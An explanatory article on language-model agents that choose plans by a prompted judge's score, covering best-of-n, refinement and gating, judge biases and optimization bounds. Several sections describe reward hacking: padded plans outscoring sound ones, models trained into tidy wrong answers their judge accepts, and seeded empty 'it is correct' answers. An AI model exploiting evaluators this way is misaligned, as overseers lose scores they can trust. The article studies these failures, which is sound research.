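# Language-Model Agents That Choose Plans by a Prompted Judge's Score

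## How a scaffold proposes, scores and selects plans

A language-model agent is a language model coupled to a program, called the scaffold, that turns some of the model's text into actions such as web searches, file edits or computer commands. The scaffold also determines when to call the model, what prompt to send and what to do with the reply. Many scaffolds call the model several times for the same job, which produces several candidate answers or plans to choose from. If a test can show which candidate to choose, the scaffold can run it. Otherwise, the scaffold often gives the candidates to a language model with a prompt that describes a good answer and asks for a score. A model used this way is called a prompted judge, or judge for short. It may be the same model that wrote the candidates, under a different prompt.

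Such a scaffold is an optimizer. It searches for outputs with high scores and uses the highest-scoring one it finds, without changing any model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network).

Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) use "scaffold" more narrowly, for code that manages control flow, maintains the prompt and runs tools for the model. They explicitly exclude methods that only sample and rank several answers, because the model's calls in those methods do not expect a response from a tool. The wider sense suits this subject better because sampling and ranking is the clearest case of optimization against a judge.

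### The parts, in one example

Suppose a small shop asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one without losing any. The agent drafts four plans, a judge scores each from 0 to 10, and the program executes the top one:

```
best_plan  = none
best_score = -1

repeat 4 times:
    plan  = generator(task)              # draft a plan
    score = judge(task, rubric, plan)    # a number from 0 to 10
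    if score > best_score:               # selection rule
        best_plan, best_score = plan, score

execute(best_plan)
```

The generator is the model call that writes a plan. The judge reads the plan together with a rubric, a list of what a good plan should have. The selection rule is ordinary code that uses only the judge's score. Only the execution step changes the shop's records.

Suppose plan 2 copies the records, compares the two databases row by row and keeps the old one running for a week. Plan 3 is longer, has neat headings and lists "comprehensive verification", but none of its steps verifies anything. The judge gives plan 2 a score of 7 and plan 3 a score of 9, so the program runs plan 3.

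The loop works the same way whatever produces the scores. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck et al., 2024) defines best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score, for any generator and any scoring function. The scoring function could be a prompted judge, a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a model trained on people's preferences to output a score. These fail in different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

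### Four arrangements

The loop above chooses among finished candidates. Each call to the generator contains only the task, so the judge's assessment of earlier drafts does not affect later ones.

A scaffold can also use the judge earlier, to search over partial plans. The generator writes only the opening steps of several plans, the judge scores these fragments, and the program drops the low-scoring ones and has the generator continue the others. Tree of Thoughts (2023) is the best-known scaffold of this type. The score now has to serve as an estimate of whether the solution so far will eventually turn out correct, which Welleck and colleagues call a value function. A wrong estimate can remove a good plan before it is complete. The generator still doesn't receive the scores, but it continues only the fragments that survived, so the judge's early scores affect every later step.

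In a refinement loop, the program adds the judge's written critique to the generator's next prompt, along with the draft. For example, the judge might give plan 1 a 6 and write "no way to undo the migration if it fails". Self-Refine (2023) uses this kind of loop, with one model in all the roles. A harness for building web applications that Anthropic described in 2026 also uses one. Of the four channels, this one carries the most information to the generator. A critique can describe the judge's criteria in some detail, which helps if those criteria are the right ones.

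The last arrangement is the acceptance gate, where the judge's verdict determines whether a change is kept or whether a task counts as done. The simplest gate returns a single bit, stop or continue, though in practice it usually includes a reason. A gate's decisions persist, whereas a bad score in best-of-n spoils only one choice. For example, if a gate wrongly accepts a change to the shop's database, later work starts from that change.

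### Score, true quality and the gap between them

The score is the number the judge returns. True quality is how good the plan is by the standard for which the judge stands in, and people, tests or outcomes can measure it: in the example, whether every customer record arrives intact. A quantity that stands in for another that is harder to measure is a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y, and give the difference a name, the proxy gap:

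Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

If an experienced database administrator would give plan 2 an 8 and plan 3 a 4, their gaps are +1 and −5. The size of a gap matters less here than its effect on the ranking. Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give, and ranking plan 3 above plan 2 is such a failure. A judge that added two points to every plan would not change which plan wins in best-of-n, but in a gate with a pass mark of 8 it would let through plans that deserved only a 6.

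Choosing plans by a judge's score raises the worry expressed in Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A judge's scores may track quality quite well across ordinary drafts, but the program selects the highest-scoring ones. A plan can score that high because it is excellent or because the judge has greatly overrated it. The more candidates the program tries, the more chances it has to find one that the judge overrates.

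Researchers call the result reward hacking, but they define it differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term whenever a system improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measurement, without improving the intended outcome. Wang and colleagues also require the true objective to get worse. Two narrower terms distinguish the two cases. Evaluator exploitation is a score gain that comes from the judge's mistakes rather than from true quality. Overoptimization is the range in which more optimization raises the score but lowers true quality.

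Suppose single drafts average 6 from both the judge and the administrator, and choosing the best of four by the judge's score raises the judge's average to 8 and the administrator's to 7. Half of the judge's gain is then evaluator exploitation, but the shop is still better off using the judge. If the best of forty gets a 9 from the judge and a 6.5 from the administrator, the scaffold has passed into overoptimization somewhere between four and forty candidates. It is not always clear from reports of reward hacking which of these happened, and whether the remedy is a better judge or simply fewer candidates depends on it.

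None of this requires intent. Plan 3 wins in best-of-n even though the generator has no access to the scores and cannot tailor its plans to them. Wang and colleagues use a similar phrase, "evaluator-level exploitation", more narrowly, for cases where the model comes to treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining different mechanisms, such as exploiting learned rewards, visible test cases or the environment a program runs in, into one rate. A padded plan that scores highly and an agent that rewrites its own tests may both get an undeserved pass, but through very different mechanisms.

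### Measuring how hard a scaffold pushes

Optimization pressure is how far a procedure shifts outputs away from what the generator alone would produce and towards high scores. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probability distribution of outputs with selection and the distribution without it. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability with selection to its probability without, weighted by the probability with selection. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

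Let the generator write padded plans like plan 3 in 20% of its drafts and plain ones in 80%, and let the judge always score a padded plan above a plain one. The program returns a plain plan only if all four drafts are plain, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Padded plans therefore go from 20% of outputs to 59%, and the divergence is

0.59 × ln(0.59 / 0.20) + 0.41 × ln(0.41 / 0.80) ≈ 0.638 − 0.274 ≈ 0.36 nats.

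With very many drafts, the output would nearly always be padded, and the divergence would approach ln(1 / 0.20), about 1.61 nats. That is the upper limit in this example because the calculation distinguishes only two kinds of plan.

KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved, not whether they have improved, so the figure would still be 0.36 if padded plans were the better ones. A short formula in n is enough to calculate it for best-of-n. A refinement loop is much harder because every critique changes the prompt, so one would have to estimate the divergence from samples.

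### The same score in reinforcement learning

Most of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where the score changes the weights. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then adjust the language model π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty, weighted by the constant β, for drifting away from π_ref, the model before this training. Welleck and colleagues show that training and selection can serve the same objective. Its ideal solution multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A developer can approach this solution by updating the weights, or by drawing many samples from the unchanged model and keeping the best, which requires extra computation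 each time someone uses the system.

Selection can be effective even though it doesn't update the model's weights. Welleck and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, a 2023 experiment in which the best of 1,024 samples, as scored by a trained reward model, was competitive with a model trained with reinforcement learning. However, an agent normally drafts far fewer candidates, and the scorer in AlpacaFarm was not a prompted judge.

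Selecting a plan doesn't change the model that generates the plans. After the shop's agent has run plan 3, one in five of its next drafts will still be padded. Training on the same judge's scores would reward the padded plans, making them more frequent in the next batch, where they would be rewarded more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a setup for observing this process when prompted judges supply the reward. The experimenters seeded a model with several families of empty answers, one of them a bare claim of correctness in another language, such as the French for "it is correct". A family seeded at 4% makes up about 4% of the model's responses when training begins. They also required a held-out judge to accept at least one such string about 10% of the time. This gives roughly one rewarded empty answer per training step, and the update can then make such answers more common.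 In a scaffold, the same acceptance would let one empty answer through without making later ones more likely.

There is some evidence that training can give a model a lasting inclination to exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use. On that benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version of V3 after reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family from around the start of 2025, and the survey calls it only suggestive.

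Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking during training has three causes. First, a score compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Second, optimization amplifies the errors this causes. Third, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other. The first two also occur when a scaffold chooses plans by score, since the judge reduces a migration plan to a single number, such as 9, and selection amplifies the resulting errors. Mutual adaptation has no close counterpart while all weights stay fixed. The closest equivalent is placing the judge's critique in the generator's context window, the text a model can see as it writes, which lets the generator adjust to the judge for as long as the critique remains there.

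### Where such scaffolds are in use

By 2026 these arrangements had moved from research code into products, many of them for writing software. Cursor, which makes a code editor, added a judge for parallel agents in December 2025. After all the agents have finished, the judge evaluates their solutions, recommends one and explains why in a comment. A later command, /best-of-n, runs one task on several models in separate copies of the code. A parent agent comments on the results, but the user chooses, and nothing enters the main copy until the user applies it, according to Cursor's *Worktrees*. A user who reads the code before choosing is a much stronger check on the judge than one who reads only the commentary.

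Anthropic offers developers a feature that combines refinement and gating. According to its documentation, *Define outcomes*, the user writes a rubric, and a grader with its own context window checks the agent's work against it. The agent receives the grader's account of which criteria failed and tries again, for up to 3 rounds by default and 20 at most. Anthropic's *Outcomes* gives as the reason for the feature that agents are "good at producing things that look done", a tendency that also makes their work hard to judge. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that task success rose by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in the company's own tests. The announcement does not explain how the testers determined success, and a gain by the grader's own standard would mean less than a gain by an independent one. It also describes a writing service, Spiral, that returns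 only drafts that meet its rubric.

The /goal command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a purer gate. The user states a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model decides whether the conversation shows that the agent has met it. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this model calls no tools and reads no files, so it can judge only what the agent has brought into the conversation. Bernstein, a program for running coding agents in parallel, also uses a cheap model as the judge by default, and its *Best-of-N delegation* caps candidates at five. In both products, the judge may well be weaker than the model whose work it assesses.

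Outside software, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses in a tournament. Agents built on the Gemini model compare hypotheses in pairs, and the results feed an Elo rating, which chess uses to rank players by their wins and losses. Another agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, so the system revises hypotheses as well as selecting them. Google Research has described the system's self-improvement as relying on this rating. Because the rating comes from the system's own debates, someone still has to test a hypothesis to find out how good it is. In May 2026, Google announced that it would begin opening the tool to individual researchers.

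Whether the shop should worry about plan 3 depends on how far picking the best of four plans, or revising a plan for twenty rounds, moves the output from what the generator would have written anyway. It also depends on whether this process favors plans that the judge overrates, so that scores go up while the records get no safer. A judge's 9 is a number that a model produces on request, and it changes no weights. It is not obvious whether such a number is a reward, in the sense that matters for predicting what an AI system will pursue, or only a filter on what the system has already written.

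## What a prompted judge's score measures, and where it errs

The judge's score of 9 for plan 3 is generated text. The model writes a number the same way it writes a word. What the number measures depends on what the instructions ask for and how well the model follows them.

### From prompt to number

A judge's instructions can be very short. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) lists four things to consider (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and asks for one integer from 0 to 100, with no explanation. It does not specify how to weigh accuracy against clarity or what separates a 70 from an 80, so both are left to the model.

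A rubric leaves less to the judge's discretion, but the rubric can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. A judge may give full credit when an answer meets only half of a compound criterion, or count something that the answer merely implies. Stronger judges made fewer of these errors, but they could not compensate for criteria the rubric lacked. On medical and science tasks, judges with the rubric preferred a model trained with that rubric as its reward, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate. A scaffold that only selects answers will probably change them less than training does, but gaps in the rubric still affect it. For example, if the shop's rubric gives credit for mentioning verification, plan 3 gets that credit.

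A scaffold can show the judge two plans and ask which is better, instead of having it score each plan alone. Comparing every pair among n plans takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or six for four plans. The scaffold can then count each plan's wins.

It can also ask the same question several times. Models usually choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Averaging several scores reduces this variation and breaks ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose much less, from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the call only for the top two candidates, and only when their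 scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with well under half the calls.

A program can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, the unit of text it writes. If the model puts 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "9", the program can record 8.4 instead of whichever number the model writes. This score is finer but not necessarily more accurate. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs of answers, when the token probabilities put the first answer's chance of being better at about 98%, it was better 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better. When it stated about 88%, the first answer was better 76% of the time. Many scaffolds can't use token probabilities, because most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues don't expose them.

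### Agreement across a dataset and choice within one prompt

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings over a large set of examples. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but the paper warns that a high correlation does not guarantee human-like judgment.

Raw agreement can be especially flattering, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

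κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Norman and colleagues tested 21 prompted judges in March and April 2026, including models released that spring. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its κ was only 0.51. The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

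Correcting for chance does not solve a further problem, which is that a scaffold never has to choose between answers to different prompts. Landesberg splits the judge's score S for candidate i on prompt x into two parts, and does the same for a reference measure of quality, O:

S(x, i) = μ_S(x) + ε_S(x, i)
O(x, i) = μ_O(x) + ε_O(x, i)

The μ terms are averages for the prompt, and the ε terms are each candidate's distance from that average. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge whose scores track this difference will correlate well with the reference over the whole dataset. Best-of-n gains nothing from this, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same μ and only the ε terms affect which one wins.

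Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer. Landesberg treats the reference labels that came with the data as a proxy for true quality. The scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

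The practical measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge obtains:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

All three quantities are averages over prompts. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

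Ties were part of the reason. Although the scale had 101 values, GPT-5 used only about twenty, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74. A perfect judge would get 0.90, but this one does no better than random choice, so the recovery is zero. It hasn't ranked anything wrongly, and its overall correlation might still be high if it gives lower scores to prompts where every answer is poor. If it could separate the top two from the others, the average would be 0.80 and the recovery about 37%.

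The results vary considerably between judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg obtained these figures for single scores:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

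GPT-5.2 did far better, so the 21% figure does not apply to every prompted judge. But the within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation for every judge.

Recovery also depends on how much the candidates differ. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Candidates in a scaffold are usually much more alike, because one generator writes them all. A pilot tested this arrangement with four fresh answers from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot used only 24 prompts, but the pilot is the closest of these tests to the shop's four drafts.

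Recalibrating the scores cannot help with selection unless it changes their order.

### Single scores against pairwise comparisons

A scaffold can get some of the missing information by asking the judge to compare answers directly. In a separate test, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where single scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

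Pairwise comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test that compared all six pairs of four candidates. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, single scores recovered 26.2% and pairwise comparisons 12.3%. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, single scores recovered 79.8% and pairwise comparisons 68.6%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. Oddly, GPT-5 recovered almost 80% here with single scores but 21% on the main benchmark. Recovery evidently depends heavily on the test set, so it is worth measuring on the scaffold's own task before choosing a method.

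### Random error and systematic error

A judge's errors can be random, or they can consistently raise or lower the scores of texts with a certain feature. These two kinds of error affect selection very differently.

Landesberg works out the random case for an idealized judge whose score is ρ times the true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both normally distributed and no ties. Expected recovery is exactly ρ, the within-prompt correlation. With ρ = 0.27, the scaffold gets 27% of the possible improvement on average. With ρ = 0, the judge calls are wasted, but the chosen plan is on average no worse than a random draft.

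Systematic error in the judge's scores can make the selected plan worse, on average, than a single draft. The generator in the earlier example writes padded plans 20% of the time. If plain plans deserve a 7 and padded ones a 5, but the judge gives them 7 and 8, a single draft has an average score of 7.2 and an average quality of 6.6. Best-of-four raises the share of padded plans to 59%, so the average score rises to about 7.6 and the quality falls to about 5.8. Asking the judge five times and averaging would not help, because the judge overrates padded plans every time.

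A consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smaller judges that Norman and colleagues tested, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means it always repeats its verdict. It also had the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

### Known biases

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. If order has no net effect, the first answer should win half the time. Its win rate differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smallest gap, and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the largest. Two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had gaps of 0.004 and 0.083. Most judges reversed their verdicts more often after a swap when the questions were harder. The median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off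 the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may differ for judges that reason before answering.

Position bias is the easiest of these to neutralize because the scaffold controls the order of the candidates. If the scaffold randomizes that order, no candidate gains a lasting advantage, and the bias becomes random error. Length and formatting are part of a candidate's text, so selection can still favor candidates because of them.

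The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) and suggest that this bias has shrunk since 2023. They used only one rubric and caution against generalizing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of its five judges favored the padding, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on its bias measure, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter answer (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In ordinary pairs, length varies along with many other things, so a weak preference for padding may not show. The expansion test seems more relevant to a scaffold, since it shows how judges respond when one candidate is simply longer. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text were more vulnerable to length than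 to position.

To test whether formatting sways a judge, presentation has to be separated from correctness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does this with a test set that puts typeset equations, step headings and labels in the wrong answers and leaves the right answers in plain text, so a judge that follows the presentation will choose the wrong answer. In another set, the wrong answers cite invented authorities. Plan 3, with its neat headings and its line about comprehensive verification, would fit into either set.

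Judges may also favor their own text, a tendency called self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Comparing the model's ratings with other judges' only partly solves this, since those judges have biases too.

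How much self-preference matters depends on the scaffold. If one model writes all four plans, a judge's bonus for that model's style works like adding the same number of points to every plan. This doesn't change which plan wins in best-of-n, but it can help a plan pass an acceptance gate. When several models compete, as with Cursor's /best-of-n command, a judge built on the same model as one contestant can favor that contestant's plan.

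### Convincing answers and correct answers

Length and formatting are visible, but an argument that reads well and reaches the wrong conclusion is harder to catch. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with grade-school math problems, where a program can check the final answer. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered the questions and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou required a fixed answer format and turned off the model's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy low enough to produce plenty of wrong answers to judge.

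Before training, the model got 21% of the answers right, and its judge accepted 72% of all answers, including 65% of the wrong ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers that the judge had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, but accuracy was still about 20%. The judge now accepted more wrong answers, and these were tidy and shorter on average than before, with errors in the arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

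That result involved training, but the judge's weakness was already there, and selection alone exposed it. In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, this time with reasoning on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Zhou compared how often the judge passed the chosen program with how often that program passed hidden tests. As the number of candidates rose from one to sixteen, the gap between these two rates grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

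Zhou attributes the error to the judge's dependence on the answer it is shown. The model solved the problems with 93% accuracy when it worked alone, but it mostly did not use that ability when shown a finished answer. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. The rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate answer still visible.

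If a judge finds its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate. A judge that is bad at the task gains little from the method. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap at sixteen candidates from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but slightly increased it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match, and two sound migration plans may share few steps. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. The judges were all small open models, so these results may not hold for the strongest judges of 2026.

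Zhou cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues showing that strong judges can give passing verdicts to trivial inputs that contain no answer, an error that length and polish cannot explain.

### Is judging easier than generating?

The case for using a judge often rests on the idea that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as finding a path through a graph. The generator must find a valid path from the premises to the conclusion, while the judge only has to check the steps of a given path. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the idea to creative work, where the writer must find something both good and new. It adds that where no exact check exists, selecting with a judge raises expected quality but guarantees nothing. Even that gain assumes that the judge's errors are not systematic.

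For many problems in computer science, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Coloring a map with few colors can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each border. Language models may not benefit from this difference. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that there is no reason to expect checking to be easier for a model that works mostly by approximate retrieval.

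In one study, GPT-4 served as both generator and judge on arithmetic puzzles, graph coloring and planning, and exact programs checked the answers. In graph coloring, the judge was right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every coloring would have been right 76.4% of the time. The judge rejected 113 of the 118 correct colorings. Only 5 of the 30 colorings it accepted were correct, so an accepted coloring was less likely to be correct than one picked at random from the test. When the judge's verdicts and criticisms guided further attempts, the share of problems solved fell from 16% to 2%.

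In Blocksworld, a planning task where blocks must be stacked in a given order, GPT-4 accepted 131 correct plans and 64 incorrect ones, and the loop raised success from 40% to 55%. In a version with the same logic but obscure names for the actions, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, and success fell from 4% to 0%. A program can check plans equally easily in both versions, so the logic doesn't explain why GPT-4 judged the second so much worse. An exact checker helped in every domain. These results are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence of how well current models judge plans.

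Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide a broader and more recent test, with 37 open models, including reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They define a judge's usefulness as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This is the improvement a scaffold would eventually get by drawing answers until the judge accepts one. Overall judging accuracy was a poor guide to it, much as in the coloring test.

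The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, and almost zero when that model was a reasoning model. One likely reason is that reasoning models had already checked their work, which left few errors for a second check by the same model to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older families. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. Training for reasoning made models more useful for judging other families' answers but less useful for judging their own.

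Judging helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. It helped less with matrix multiplication, where models have no shortcut for checking the product, and with factual questions, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier finding of no gap between generating and judging on a set of factual questions, and attributes this to the models already knowing the facts well. The paper also cites tasks on which models generate better than they judge.

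None of the nine benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used is a planning task. Evaluating a migration plan involves both checking its steps and using information that isn't in the plan. A judge can tell from the plan alone whether it deletes the old database before the copy has finished. But the judge also needs to know whether the export tool drops records with malformed dates, and if the generator lacked that information, a judge built on the same model probably lacks it too.

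## Choosing the best of n candidates: how much optimization this is

The shop's program drafts four plans because its loop is set to run four times. A developer could change this to 40 or 400 by editing one number, which would give the program more chances to find both excellent plans and overrated ones.

### How far selection can move the output

Suppose the judge never gives two drafts the same score. Let u be the share of the generator's possible drafts that score lower than a given draft, so that u = 0.9 for a draft that beats 90% of them. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which means a density of 1. The best of n drafts ranks below u only if all n drafts do, and this has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

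KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/n. The derivation does not use true quality, so the result is the same for a perfect judge and for one that only gives longer plans higher scores.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence, at most | Chance of outscoring a fresh draft, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
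| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 94% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% |

The last column, n/(n + 1), is the probability that the winning draft would outscore one more draft drawn afterward. Each of the n + 1 drafts would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one would win once in n + 1 times. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many drafts.

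The KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), though many papers had treated it as exact. If no single output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the formula. The formula is therefore nearly exact when the generator almost never writes the same text twice. A migration plan of several pages easily meets this condition, but a short answer may not. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts the program draws. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different method and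 extends it to other measures of divergence.

There is also a limit on how much more likely selection can make any one plan. A plan can win only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times the generator's chance of writing it in one attempt. Best-of-four can therefore make a bad plan at most four times as likely.

A scaffold can instead keep drafting until a plan reaches a pass mark. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is then ln(1/w), where w is the share of drafts that pass. If one draft in ten passes, the divergence is 2.3 nats and the scaffold needs ten drafts on average. Best-of-ten also uses ten drafts, but its divergence is only 1.4 nats.

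### Reinforcement learning, and why KL does not predict harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on this scale, using trained reward models and GPT-3-series generators. Even 60,000 drafts per prompt came to only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement, because each training step starts from the model produced by the previous step, while best-of-n always samples from the original generator. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n could not practically match the divergence of a training run that ended at 20 nats, because it would need about 1.3 billion drafts.

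Comparable figures for newer models are scarce, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite these experiments.

Reinforcement learning's larger divergence did not bring proportionally more harm. At a given KL, it improved the answers less than best-of-n but also overoptimized less. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike at equal reward-model scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in true quality. They concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

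How much harm a given KL does depends on where the scorer's errors lie, as a small example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows. A generator has five possible outputs, and two flawed scorers rate them:

| Output | Generator's probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
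| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draft has an average quality of 0.31. By the table's figures, best-of-four with scorer A moves the output by 0.57 nats and doubles the average quality to 0.62. With scorer B, it moves the output slightly less, by 0.49 nats, and the average quality falls to 0.05. Scorer A's large errors are on outputs that the generator rarely writes, so they hardly matter with four drafts. Scorer B overrates the worst output, which the generator writes half the time. With 1,000 drafts, scorer A also lowers the average quality, to about 0.10, because output e is almost always chosen.

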